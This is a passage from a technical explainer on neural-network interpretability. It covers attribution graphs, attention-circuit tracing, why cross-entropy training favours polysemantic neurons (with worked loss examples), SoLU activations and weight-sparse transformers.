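JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty based on the function $\tanh$. Since $\tanh$ levels off, the penalty for a very strong activation is little more than for a moderately strong one, which brings the total penalty closer to a count of active features. There is still an incentive to combine features, because a pure count would penalise one combined feature half as much as two separate ones, compared with about 71 percent as much in the earlier example with "the" and physics.

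Ameisen and colleagues trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest version for the 18-layer model replaced all the MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 percent of test prompts. They tested only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident, which leaves out the easiest predictions. Replacing every layer is difficult partly because errors in one layer can grow in later ones, which can't happen with a single layer.

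To study one prompt more accurately, Ameisen and colleagues add back the error at each layer and hold the attention weights and layer normalisation at their original values. The output then matches the original exactly, and each feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activation times a fixed weight. This recovers some of the simplicity of the one-layer transformer, where a feature's logit weights are the same for all text. But it does so only for that prompt, because different attention weights would give different effects. The researchers also looked for connections that hold across prompts, but interference often made these harder to interpret.

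Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Removing the less important parts typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour that the graph explains. The error terms have no interpretation, and the replacement model can reach the original model's answer through a different mechanism, so researchers have to check the graph by changing features in the original.

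The graphs also show what information moves from one position to another, but not why a head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The word "National" seemed to have very little influence. They hypothesize that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph can't show. A graph would also miss the central step of an induction head. With attention fixed, it can show that the head copied B, but not that the head attended to B because A came before it.

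### Features in attention layers

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with a method called ACC++. When a head attends from one token to another, the method splits the attention score into contributions from earlier components of the model along particular directions. It removes the most important contributions one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions count as the causes of the attention, and the method then applies the same steps to the heads that produced them. It works on the original model, without a transcoder.

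Franco and colleagues mainly tested it on sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the model should predict "Anna". On this task, the circuits in Gemma-2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, averaged 87 components, compared with 688 for an earlier version of the method. They also traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B, which also answered "Austin". But the method treats each MLP layer as a single component, so it can't show which features inside the layer matter. It complements the cross-layer transcoder, which explains MLP layers and takes attention as given.

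A language model wrote a short description of each contribution. In another test, a contribution counted as interpretable if its description matched contexts where the contribution was strong better than it matched random contexts. This was true of 63 percent of contributions in GPT-2 Small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The test is lenient, since a description can pass without being complete.

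In 2023, Bricken and colleagues thought that many of the reasons to expect superposition in MLP layers also apply to attention layers, but they knew of no clear example. We can also expect the residual stream to be more crowded in deep models, because more layers write to it. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer, 512 neurons write to 128 dimensions, a ratio of four to one. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Attention heads have to pick out the information they need from this shared space, and each typically reads only 64 or 128 dimensions of it.

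The results from ACC++ suggest that a single attention head can serve several purposes. When Franco and colleagues gave models the same task in different languages, the circuits reused many of the same components, but the contributions that controlled attention were often specific to one language. Such a head resembles a polysemantic neuron, but this doesn't establish superposition, because a head with enough dimensions could keep the languages apart without interference.

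## Why next-token training does not yield one feature per neuron

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders recover features from neurons that mix them. It would be simpler to train a language model whose neurons don't mix features, which Elhage and colleagues had listed as a possible remedy for superposition. Bricken and colleagues at first expected such a model to predict text much worse than an ordinary one but still be very useful for research, even if it had no practical use. After significant work, they gave up the idea because they had come to believe that a language model without superposition would still have polysemantic neurons.

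### The argument

A network with superposition identifies a feature by a combination of active neurons. The surest way to prevent superposition is therefore to let only one neuron be active on each token. The argument then has five steps:

1. If neurons are either on or off and at most one is on, the layer has only as many states as it has neurons, plus one state in which they are all off.
2. Text contains more features than that.
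3. The model must therefore either give each neuron one feature and ignore the rest, or let neurons respond to several features.
4. Letting neurons respond to several features gives a lower cross-entropy loss.
5. Training lowers the loss, so it produces polysemantic neurons.

Bricken and colleagues support the claim about cross-entropy with a small example. Their conclusion extends well beyond models with one active neuron. Because language models are trained on cross-entropy, Bricken and colleagues don't believe any change of architecture can make a language model fully monosemantic.

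### One neuron and four features

Suppose a text has four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, all four are equally common, and each is always followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, so it can make only two different predictions.

If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty whenever A is present. The rest of the time it has to divide its probability equally among three tokens, which gives a loss of $\ln 3$. This happens three quarters of the time, so the average loss is

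$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 .$$

If the neuron is on for both A and B, two tokens remain possible whether it is on or off, so the loss is always $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The neuron that mixes A and B therefore gives better predictions than the neuron for A. A neuron that never turned on would give a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

The mixed neuron is not an example of superposition, because the model has no separate representations of A and B. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each of them to a chosen accuracy. Two sparse features that share one dimension of a toy autoencoder meet this definition, since a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly. In the example with four features, even the best decoder could explain only a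 third of the variance in whether A is present. A sparse autoencoder couldn't separate A from B either, because both produce the same activation.

Bricken and colleagues give the two losses without a general rule, but one follows from information theory. The entropy of a variable, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how uncertain its value is. Let $T$ be the next token and $N$ the state of the neuron. The best prediction in each state is the actual frequency of the tokens in that state, so the lowest possible loss is the uncertainty about $T$ that remains when one knows $N$. In this example the token also reveals which feature was present, and therefore whether the neuron was on. Knowing $N$ then removes exactly $H(N)$ of the uncertainty:

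$$\text{loss} = H(T) - H(N)$$

$H(T)$ is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, which the model can't change. A neuron that is on a quarter of the time has an entropy of 0.56, and one that is on half of the time has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for an on/off neuron. Subtracting each neuron's entropy from $H(T)$ gives the two losses. A neuron for one rare feature is almost always off, so it usually gives the model very little information.

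### Cross-entropy and squared error

The result depends on the loss function. Bricken and colleagues note that under mean squared error, polysemantic and monosemantic solutions may be equally good. They give no numbers, but it is easy to redo their example. Suppose that the model outputs one number for each token, and that the target is 1 for the token that comes next and 0 for the others. If $k$ equally likely tokens remain possible, the best output for each of them is $1/k$, and the expected squared error is

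$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^2 + (k-1)\,\tfrac{1}{k^2} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{k} .$$

A neuron that fires only for A leaves three possible tokens three quarters of the time, so the loss is $\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac23 = 0.5$. A neuron that fires for either A or B always leaves two possible tokens, so the loss is also 0.5.

When a model ignores a large group of features, its squared error never exceeds 1 here, but its cross-entropy keeps growing with the number of tokens that remain possible. With a hundred equally likely tokens, for example, the squared error is 0.99 and the cross-entropy is 4.6. A model that represents one feature perfectly and leaves everything else in one large group therefore has a high loss under cross-entropy.

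Since the two solutions have the same squared error, a small change in the data can make the monosemantic one better. If A has a probability of 0.28 and the other features 0.24 each, a neuron for A alone has a squared error of 0.480, compared with 0.498 for a neuron for A and B. The cross-entropy loss is still clearly lower for the neuron for A and B, at 0.69 compared with 0.79.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* that networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different neurons. They mixed 512 sparse features at random into 64 numbers, and trained networks with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover the features under squared error. Many neurons were polysemantic at low learning rates, but at the highest rate 508 of the 512 features had at least one neuron that responded to nothing else. Starting the neurons'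 biases at about $-1$ could also steer training towards monosemantic solutions. When the networks had to output absolute values instead, the more monosemantic ones had a lower loss.

These results made it seem possible to get readable neurons without increasing the loss. But Bricken and colleagues, who include Jermyn, report that later work on more realistic tasks suggested the equal losses were specific to the task in the earlier study.

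The difference between the loss functions also matters for sparse autoencoders, which are meant to produce monosemantic features. They train on squared error, which Bricken and colleagues say avoids the problem in their example. Squared error alone can leave a monosemantic and a polysemantic feature tied, but the sparsity penalty can break the tie. Suppose that A, B, C and D each produce an activation vector of length one, all four perpendicular, and that the dictionary has room for only one feature. If the autoencoder also learns the best constant offset, a dictionary feature for A alone and one for both A and B each give a squared error of 0.5. The sparsity penalty is proportional to the dictionary feature's average activation, which is 0.29 for A alone and 0.50 for A and B, so the total loss is lower for the feature that represents only A.

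In this calculation A and B never occur together. When features do occur together, the penalty can have the opposite effect, as it can with "the" and physics. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders mix features because they have to reconstruct activations accurately with a limited code. According to the paper, this mixing depends on how often two features are active together, even if they are uncorrelated. For instance, two independent features that are each active 90 percent of the time are active together 81 percent of the time. Squared error therefore removes only one of the reasons for a dictionary to mix features.

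### When dedicated neurons win

Bricken and colleagues worked through only the case of one neuron and four equally common features. The calculations below use different numbers in the same example and are not from their paper.

Suppose first that A has a probability of $1/2$ and the other three features $1/6$ each. A neuron for A alone gives a loss of $\tfrac12 \ln 3 \approx 0.55$, and a neuron for A and B gives 0.61. The monosemantic neuron has the lower loss because it is on half of the time. If the other three features are equally common, a neuron for A alone is best whenever A's probability is above 0.4.

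Now suppose that there are eight equally common features and several neurons, of which at most one can be on. With three neurons, the layer has four states. It can use them to divide the features into four pairs, with a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If each neuron has its own feature instead, the other five features all share the state in which every neuron is off, and the loss is $\tfrac58 \ln 5 \approx 1.01$. The advantage of sharing shrinks as the number of neurons grows:

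| Neurons | Lowest loss if each neuron has one feature | Lowest loss if neurons can share features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

With seven neurons, seven features have their own neuron and the eighth is present when all the neurons are off. Six neurons are enough for dedicated neurons to do as well as shared ones, because the only two features that the model can't tell apart can both be represented by all the neurons being off.

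The example therefore shows that cross-entropy favours polysemantic neurons when neurons are scarce. To conclude that a language model with one feature per neuron is impossible, one also has to assume that no practical model can have enough neurons.

The assumption is plausible for language, since even the largest dictionary didn't seem to include every feature of the 512-neuron transformer. The entropy rule, that the loss is lowest when the states are as equally common as possible, suggests which features could have their own neuron. With $K$ neurons there are $K+1$ states, so any feature with a probability of at least $1/(K+1)$ should have a state to itself, while rarer features may have to share. For 512 neurons, this threshold is about 0.2 percent of tokens. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training data, so even a neuron for all Arabic text might have to respond to something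 else as well. This is only a rough guide, because real features occur together and rarely determine the next token.

The example also depends on neurons being either on or off. A ReLU neuron can be active to different degrees, and this makes polysemanticity more attractive. Suppose that the neuron's activation $a$ is 0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 3 for D. If the tokens have the numbers $k = 0, 1, 2, 3$ in the same order, the model can use the logits

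$$5\,(2ak - k^2) .$$

For every value of $a$, the correct token has the largest logit. When $a = 1$, for instance, the four logits are 0, 5, 0 and $-15$. The average loss with this one neuron is about 0.01, while an on/off neuron can't get it below 0.69. The neuron responds to three unrelated features, and only the strength of its response distinguishes them. Training might not find this solution, but the solution shows that limiting a layer to one active neuron doesn't limit each neuron to one feature.

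### The experiments with one active neuron

Experiments also supported the argument. Bricken and colleagues tried several times to train models with sparser activations, in the most extreme cases with only one neuron active at a time. They report that individual neurons could still be polysemantic. Brian Chen ran these experiments and afterwards devised the four-feature example.

The paper describes the experiments in a few sentences and gives no figures. It doesn't report how large the models were, how well they predicted text, how many of their neurons were polysemantic or how the researchers judged this, and it doesn't describe any of the mixed neurons. Two accounts in the paper also differ slightly. The main text refers to activations with exactly one active neuron, while according to the statement of contributions, neurons "typically activated in isolation". If two neurons were sometimes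 active together, some superposition would still have been possible.

Without figures, one can't tell whether the experiments support the scarcity explanation. If scarcity was the cause, wider layers should have had a smaller share of polysemantic neurons, and common features should have been the first to get their own neurons. Neither prediction would be hard to test in a small language model, but no replication seems to have appeared by 2026.

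There is a little more evidence that forcing activations to be sparse can backfire. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a January 2024 update in which Anthropic found that a one-layer transformer with forced sparsity can start to represent features non-linearly. The post compares the mechanism to the competition between tokens in attention. A non-linear code is a problem for interpretability even without superposition, because methods that look for directions may miss it. For example, the features of the neuron with four activation levels all lie along one direction, so the direction alone doesn't identify any of them.

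### Is "A or B" a feature?

Under the broadest definition of a feature, no neuron is polysemantic. Even the neuron in the example would count as perfectly representing a single feature, "A or B".

Elhage and colleagues tentatively defined a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron, which is more helpful. In the example, three neurons are enough to tell all four features apart, and a network with three neurons would not need a neuron that combined A and B. The pairing is also arbitrary, since combining A with C or D would give the same loss, and separately trained networks would often pair the features differently.

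This definition is harder to apply to real features, because almost any of them might split in a larger network. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 features, one feature responds to all base64 text. Their dictionary of 4,096 has three base64 features, one responding mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The base64 feature in the small dictionary is thus also an "A or B or C", but nobody would call it polysemantic, because its parts have something in common, unlike those of a neuron that responds to Korean text and HTTP requests.

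This matters for the argument, because training should prefer to combine features with something in common. In the original example, every feature predicts a different token, so all pairs are equally good. Suppose instead that A and B are related. Each is followed half of the time by a token that they share and otherwise by a token of its own, and the same is true of C and D. One can then calculate the loss for each kind of neuron:

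| The neuron is on for | Loss |
|---|---|
| A and B (related) | 1.04 |
| A only | 1.34 |
| A and C (unrelated) | 1.39 |

The best neuron combines related features, and a researcher would probably describe it as monosemantic but broad. Combining unrelated features is now worse than giving the neuron to A alone, so in this case a shortage of neurons produces broad features rather than mixtures of unrelated ones. This calculation doesn't come from Bricken and colleagues, and it doesn't refute their experiments, since a model may also run out of related features to combine. But it shows why the missing descriptions of the mixed neurons matter. A neuron for several European languages would hinder interpretability much less than a neuron for citations and Korean.

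Even in ordinary models, researchers can disagree about whether a particular neuron represents one concept or several. Bricken and colleagues treat the neuron closest to the Arabic-script feature as a mixture of languages. It could also represent the single concept of non-English text, since many of the same English words become less likely in all of these languages.

A comment under *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* suggests that some neurons may represent a single concept that researchers fail to recognise. In its example, someone who knows little thermodynamics studies a direction that tracks entropy. The direction becomes more active when a system warms up and also when two gases mix, so this person might conclude that it is polysemantic. Researchers can test a proposed concept with new inputs that have the suspected common property but belong to neither of the known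 groups. If the neuron responds to them too, the single concept becomes more credible. For most polysemantic neurons, nobody has proposed a concept to test.

A neuron can also appear to mix features because of how researchers group the inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of polysemanticity overlook whether the inputs share a word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and texts about money may seem to represent two concepts when it only responds to the word. The result also depends on the measure. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron in GPT-2 as polysemantic if it is among the 30 percent most active neurons for more than one class of text. On IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews, the overlap was more than 60 percent, but chance alone would produce about 30 percent. The two classes also have a lot in common, so many of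 the shared neurons may respond to film reviews in general.

### Polysemanticity by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) showed that neurons can become polysemantic by accident even when there are enough of them, so widening the layer does not necessarily solve the problem. Training starts from random weights, and by chance one neuron may be the best early match for two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes. Training then strengthens both connections.

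Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, demonstrates this in a variant of the toy autoencoder with at least as many neurons as features. Only one feature is active at a time, there are no biases, and a penalty on the hidden activations encourages the network to use few neurons for each feature. If $W_{ik}$ is the weight between feature $i$ and neuron $k$, and one ignores interference and constant factors, the size of the weight changes at the rate

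$$(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)\,|W_{ik}| - \lambda .$$

The growth term is proportional to the weight, while the penalty $\lambda$ shrinks all weights by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until each feature has only one neuron left. This is usually the neuron that happened to start with the largest weight.

Sometimes two features share a neuron. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of the weights soon shrinks to zero. If the signs are opposite, one feature, such as dogs, can make the neuron positive, and the other, such as airplanes, can make it negative. The ReLU at the output then separates them perfectly, as it does with opposite pairs in the original toy autoencoder. This solution has no error, so training does not move the features to separate neurons.

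One can estimate how often this happens. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features. The chance that both members of a pair start with the same best neuron is $1/m$, and the chance of opposite signs is one half. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

$$\frac{n^2}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{2} = \frac{n^2}{4m} .$$

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the results fitted this formula fairly well. The formula predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons in the smallest network and 4 in the largest, which has 16 times as many neurons as features. A network with 256 features would need more than 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number below one.

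Unlike the polysemanticity in Bricken and colleagues' example, this kind doesn't improve the model's predictions. Separate neurons for dogs and airplanes would do equally well, but training happens not to produce them.

The artificial set-up makes accidents more likely. A commenter on the report objected that the result probably depends on features never being active together. If dogs and airplanes appear at once, their effects on the shared neuron cancel and the network outputs neither, so training would tend to separate them. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were active independently and often enough. One of the researchers agreed that this was worth testing, but expected most unrelated features in real data to occur together so rarely that the accidents would persist.

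The hidden layer in this experiment also differs from a real MLP layer in that it has no activation function, so its neurons can be negative. ReLU neurons can't be negative, so two features can't share one by using opposite signs. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that two features could instead share a neuron if they occur in different contexts and the rest of the network uses the context to tell them apart. They also acknowledge that the penalty on hidden activations is not the main reason neurons have a special status in modern networks.

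The networks of Jermyn and colleagues avoid several of these problems. They had ReLU neurons, twice as many neurons as features, about eight features active at once, and no need for a penalty on activations. Some still became mostly polysemantic, and which ones did depended only on the learning rate. This supports the general claim that the course of training can determine whether neurons are readable. However, the polysemantic neurons were different in that most of them responded to a majority of the features, and Jermyn and colleagues couldn't work out what the neurons did in the most polysemantic networks.

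The forum note *Superposition without compression* goes further and claims that mixed solutions are the default even in networks with enough capacity, because vastly more low-loss solutions are mixed than monosemantic. Counting solutions doesn't establish this, since training doesn't sample them at random. The results with different learning rates and starting biases show that the same network can reliably reach the rarer monosemantic solutions.

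Nobody knows how much of the polysemanticity in language models is accidental. Lecomte and colleagues suggest measuring how much performance networks would lose if their neurons were less polysemantic, which would show how much of it is avoidable. The best remedy depends on the answer. Adding neurons helps directly when a model has too few, but it is an inefficient way to prevent accidental polysemanticity, because the number of neurons has to grow with the square of the number of features. Lecomte and colleagues instead suggest splitting a neuron that represents two features. This would involve copying the neuron, halving the outgoing weights so that the output stays the same, adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights, and continuing training in the hope that each copy keeps one of the features. They report no test of this idea.

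## Architectures designed for readable neurons, and what they cost

Before Bricken and colleagues concluded that language models can't be fully monosemantic, researchers had tried several ways of making neurons readable by design. Later work restricted a network's connections instead of its activity. Some of these designs clearly help, but each has a drawback, which doesn't always show up as a higher loss.

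### What superposition is worth

Superposition is easy to remove from a toy autoencoder. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues suggest adding $\lambda \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert_1$ to the loss, which penalises the total size of the hidden activations. The network then keeps a feature only if representing it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. The penalty also favours features that line up with single neurons. For a direction of length one, the absolute activations sum to 1 if it uses one neuron, but to 2 if it is spread evenly over four, because each is then one half. The network drops the less important features, so the error rises.

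A small reduction in superposition should barely increase the loss, because training settles on an amount where slightly more or less makes no difference. Removing all superposition from a language model would probably increase the loss a lot, because many of the model's features are extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about several of them, though their names presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens, so a neuron for one of them would be inactive almost all the time.

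They therefore expect a model with superposition to match a monosemantic one that has many times as many neurons. They don't estimate the ratio for a language model, but they derive a limit for the toy autoencoder from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from a few measurements. If each of $n$ features is active with probability $p$, the number of hidden dimensions must satisfy

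$$m = \Omega\big(n\,p\,\ln(1/p)\big).$$

The number of features per dimension can then be at most proportional to $1/(p \ln(1/p))$. Ignoring the constant factor, this is about 145 for features active one time in a thousand and about 72,000 for features active one time in a million. The limit applies to storing features and doesn't show how many features a layer can compute with.

Elhage and colleagues then question whether neurons are the right thing to count, since the real constraint on a model is computation. In a standard transformer, computation grows with the number of neurons, because every neuron requires the same computation on every token, whether or not it is active. In a model that used computation only on active neurons, sharing a neuron between features would save almost nothing. If two independent features are each active on 1 percent of tokens, a neuron they share is active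 on 1.99 percent, while two dedicated neurons are active on 1 percent each, or 2 percent in total. The small saving comes from tokens on which both features are active and interfere.

Many current large language models are mixture-of-experts models, which divide the neurons of an MLP layer into blocks called experts. A small component called the router chooses which experts to run on each token. If one expert in eight runs, the layer can have eight times as many neurons for about the same computation. Neurons for German, for example, don't need to run on French text. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition, because superposition and experts both rely on features being active much less often than neurons.

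They did not test this prediction, and the effect may be limited. The router switches whole blocks on and off, so a German text about Harry Potter might need neurons from two different experts. Within an expert, features can still outnumber neurons. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* counts any overlap between two features as superposition, so its results don't directly show whether these models represent fewer features per dimension. Less superposition also wouldn't guarantee monosemantic neurons, since neurons that mix features can give a lower cross-entropy loss even where superposition is impossible.

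### Softmax linear units

A few months before the toy-model paper, much the same group had tried to discourage superposition in language models of realistic size. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the MLP layers a new activation function:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} \odot \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{x})$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. SoLU replaces GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that acts on each neuron separately. In SoLU, the softmax makes each neuron's output depend on the other neurons too. In a layer of four neurons, the input $(4,0,0,0)$ stays almost unchanged at about $(3.8,0,0,0)$, while $(1,1,1,1)$ shrinks to $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. SoLU therefore largely preserves a feature that has its own neuron and greatly weakens one spread over many neurons. It can also weaken features that have their own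 neurons when several are active at once. The input $(4,1,4,1)$ becomes roughly $(2,0,2,0)$, so the two strong neurons each lose about half of their activity.

With SoLU alone, neurons seemed much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding layer normalisation after SoLU removed this gap. The group trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, and each performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. The models did somewhat better at arithmetic and somewhat worse at trivia questions, and training was less than 1 percent slower.

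To measure interpretability, three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, typically reading 20 passages on which it was strongly active, and marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60 percent of neurons were interpretable with the new architecture, compared with about 35 percent in the ordinary versions. In the 64-layer model, the shares were 42 percent and 33 percent, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

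Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. The largest model's neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. The researchers also rated a 16-layer model that had the extra normalisation but not SoLU. It scored about halfway between the other two versions, so the competition between neurons may account for only part of the improvement.

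SoLU models have neurons that would have been hard to find in ordinary models. The group that found them had previously made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layer of any language model. A one-layer SoLU model has a neuron that responds to base64 text and makes mixed-case strings more likely as the next token. In larger SoLU models, the early layers have separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A neuron in a middle layer responds to numbers only when they count people. In the last layer, one neuron responds to "st" and makes "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model spell out "stragglers" token by token.

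The extra normalisation step seems to have restored performance partly by letting superposition back in. Layer normalisation divides a vector by its standard deviation, so multiplying the whole vector by a positive number beforehand makes no difference. The denominator of the softmax only does this, which means that

$$\mathrm{LN}\big(\mathbf{x} \odot \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{x})\big) = \mathrm{LN}\big(\mathbf{x} \odot e^{\mathbf{x}}\big).$$

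If SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, the normalisation enlarges it again before it reaches the next matrix, unless a strongly active neuron dominates the vector. Elhage and colleagues suspect that their models have some features aligned with neurons and others hidden in weak activations. Anyone who looks only at SoLU's output could easily miss the hidden ones and believe they understand all the features.

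One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this pattern. After the normalisation step, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. He found the effect striking, but he knew which examples came from before the step and which came from after it, so his judgement may have been biased.

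SoLU therefore made some features easier to read than in an ordinary model and probably made others harder. Elhage and colleagues still considered it an improvement. Performance recovered when the model could use superposition again, which they took as circumstantial evidence for the superposition hypothesis.

The researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability because it was based only on strong activations. A design that makes strong activations easier to interpret can raise the score without making neurons monosemantic.

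### Readable solutions with the same loss

Jermyn and colleagues tried to steer training towards a more readable solution without changing the activation function. Their networks could reach the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. To count these neurons, they presented each feature alone and added up each neuron's responses. A neuron counted as monosemantic if its response to one feature made up more than 99.9 percent of the total. This test is much stricter than judging neurons by reading passages, and it is possible only because the features are known.

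The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. Because 512 features share 64 input dimensions, other features produce a small input to a neuron even when its own feature is absent. A negative bias keeps the neuron off unless its input exceeds this interference.

To exploit this, Jermyn and colleagues started the biases at about $-1$, while a neuron's typical input was about one eighth. No neuron was active at first, so the gradient of the error was zero. Weight decay on the biases then moved them slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond. The team turned off the decay for the second half of training, so the finished networks minimised the original loss. These networks were about as monosemantic as the best ones trained with a penalty on activations, and had slightly lower loss.

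The method's effect on the loss depended on the number of neurons. Starting with negative biases made no visible difference in networks with up to 128 neurons, made the loss slightly worse with 256 to 512, and made it slightly better once there were more neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons, which agrees with the example of one neuron and four features. Every feature could have its own neuron only if there were somewhat more neurons than features, which is hard to achieve in a language model. The method also stopped working on dense data, with almost no monosemantic neurons left when the average example had about twice as many active features as input dimensions.

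Adding neurons requires more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid this by keeping only a random subset of the connections, fixed before training. Removing even a modest share raised the loss so much that ordinary dense layers performed better for the same computation.

Even the most readable networks kept a group of highly polysemantic neurons, so part of their computation didn't divide into separate features. The number of these neurons roughly matched the number of input dimensions, with 33 for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128. Together they pass a rough linear copy of the input to the output, which lets the network give some weight to signals too weak to pass the monosemantic neurons' thresholds.

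Bricken and colleagues point out that language models don't train on squared error, so these equal losses may not carry over to them. When the task was instead to compute absolute values, negative starting biases no longer reliably produced monosemantic neurons unless the researchers also slowed the weight decay or raised the learning rate.

### Transformers with few connections

SoLU and activation penalties limit how many neurons are active. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the number of connections instead in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can read from or write to just a few dimensions of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many dimensions.

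The models were trained on Python code with the usual cross-entropy loss. Each training step ended by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Training began with dense models and reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of the run. A weight set to zero could return if a later update made it large enough, so training chose the connections, unlike in the experiment by Jermyn and colleagues. The models also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point. A separate dense table stored how often one token follows another, so the sparse weights didn't have to learn this.

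To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quote to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss with the rest of the model frozen at its average activation. The nodes of a circuit are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a component reads or writes one dimension of the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them. When sparse and dense models had the same loss on the training data, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges. Disabling a circuit alone severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

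Part of the difference in size comes from how Gao and colleagues counted edges. Their search removes nodes, then counts every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes as an edge. Ten neurons that read ten dimensions have a hundred edges in a dense model, even if most of those weights hardly matter, but may have only a few in a sparse model. Freezing nodes at their average is also a fairly lenient test. In early experiments, they found it much harder to preserve performance when they replaced supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs.

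The circuits worked out by hand are stronger evidence. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active on both single and double opening quotes, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's activity to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where its sign determines which closing quote becomes more likely.

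Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens, and a head in a later layer tests whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, so this explanation predicts that the model will omit the second closing bracket in long nested lists. The model does make this mistake, as do similarly capable dense models. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment makes the model close a simple list with two brackets instead of one.

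A third circuit tracks whether a variable contains a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the variable receives its value. When the name appears again, a head in a later layer uses the copy to find that place. Like an induction head, this circuit needs two attention layers.

Researchers would like to find such circuits without writing a task first, by following the connections from one node to the next. This is practical only if the nodes have few other connections:

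| Circuit | Main parts | Connections to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 |

Gao and colleagues are optimistic about doing this only for the string circuit. In the bracket circuit, they also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. They chose all three circuits because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

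Sparser weights give smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduces both circuit size and loss, because there are more possible connections to choose from. Training on more text lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger. This is a small reason to doubt that very long training makes a model easier to interpret, as Bricken and colleagues had hoped for their one-layer transformer.

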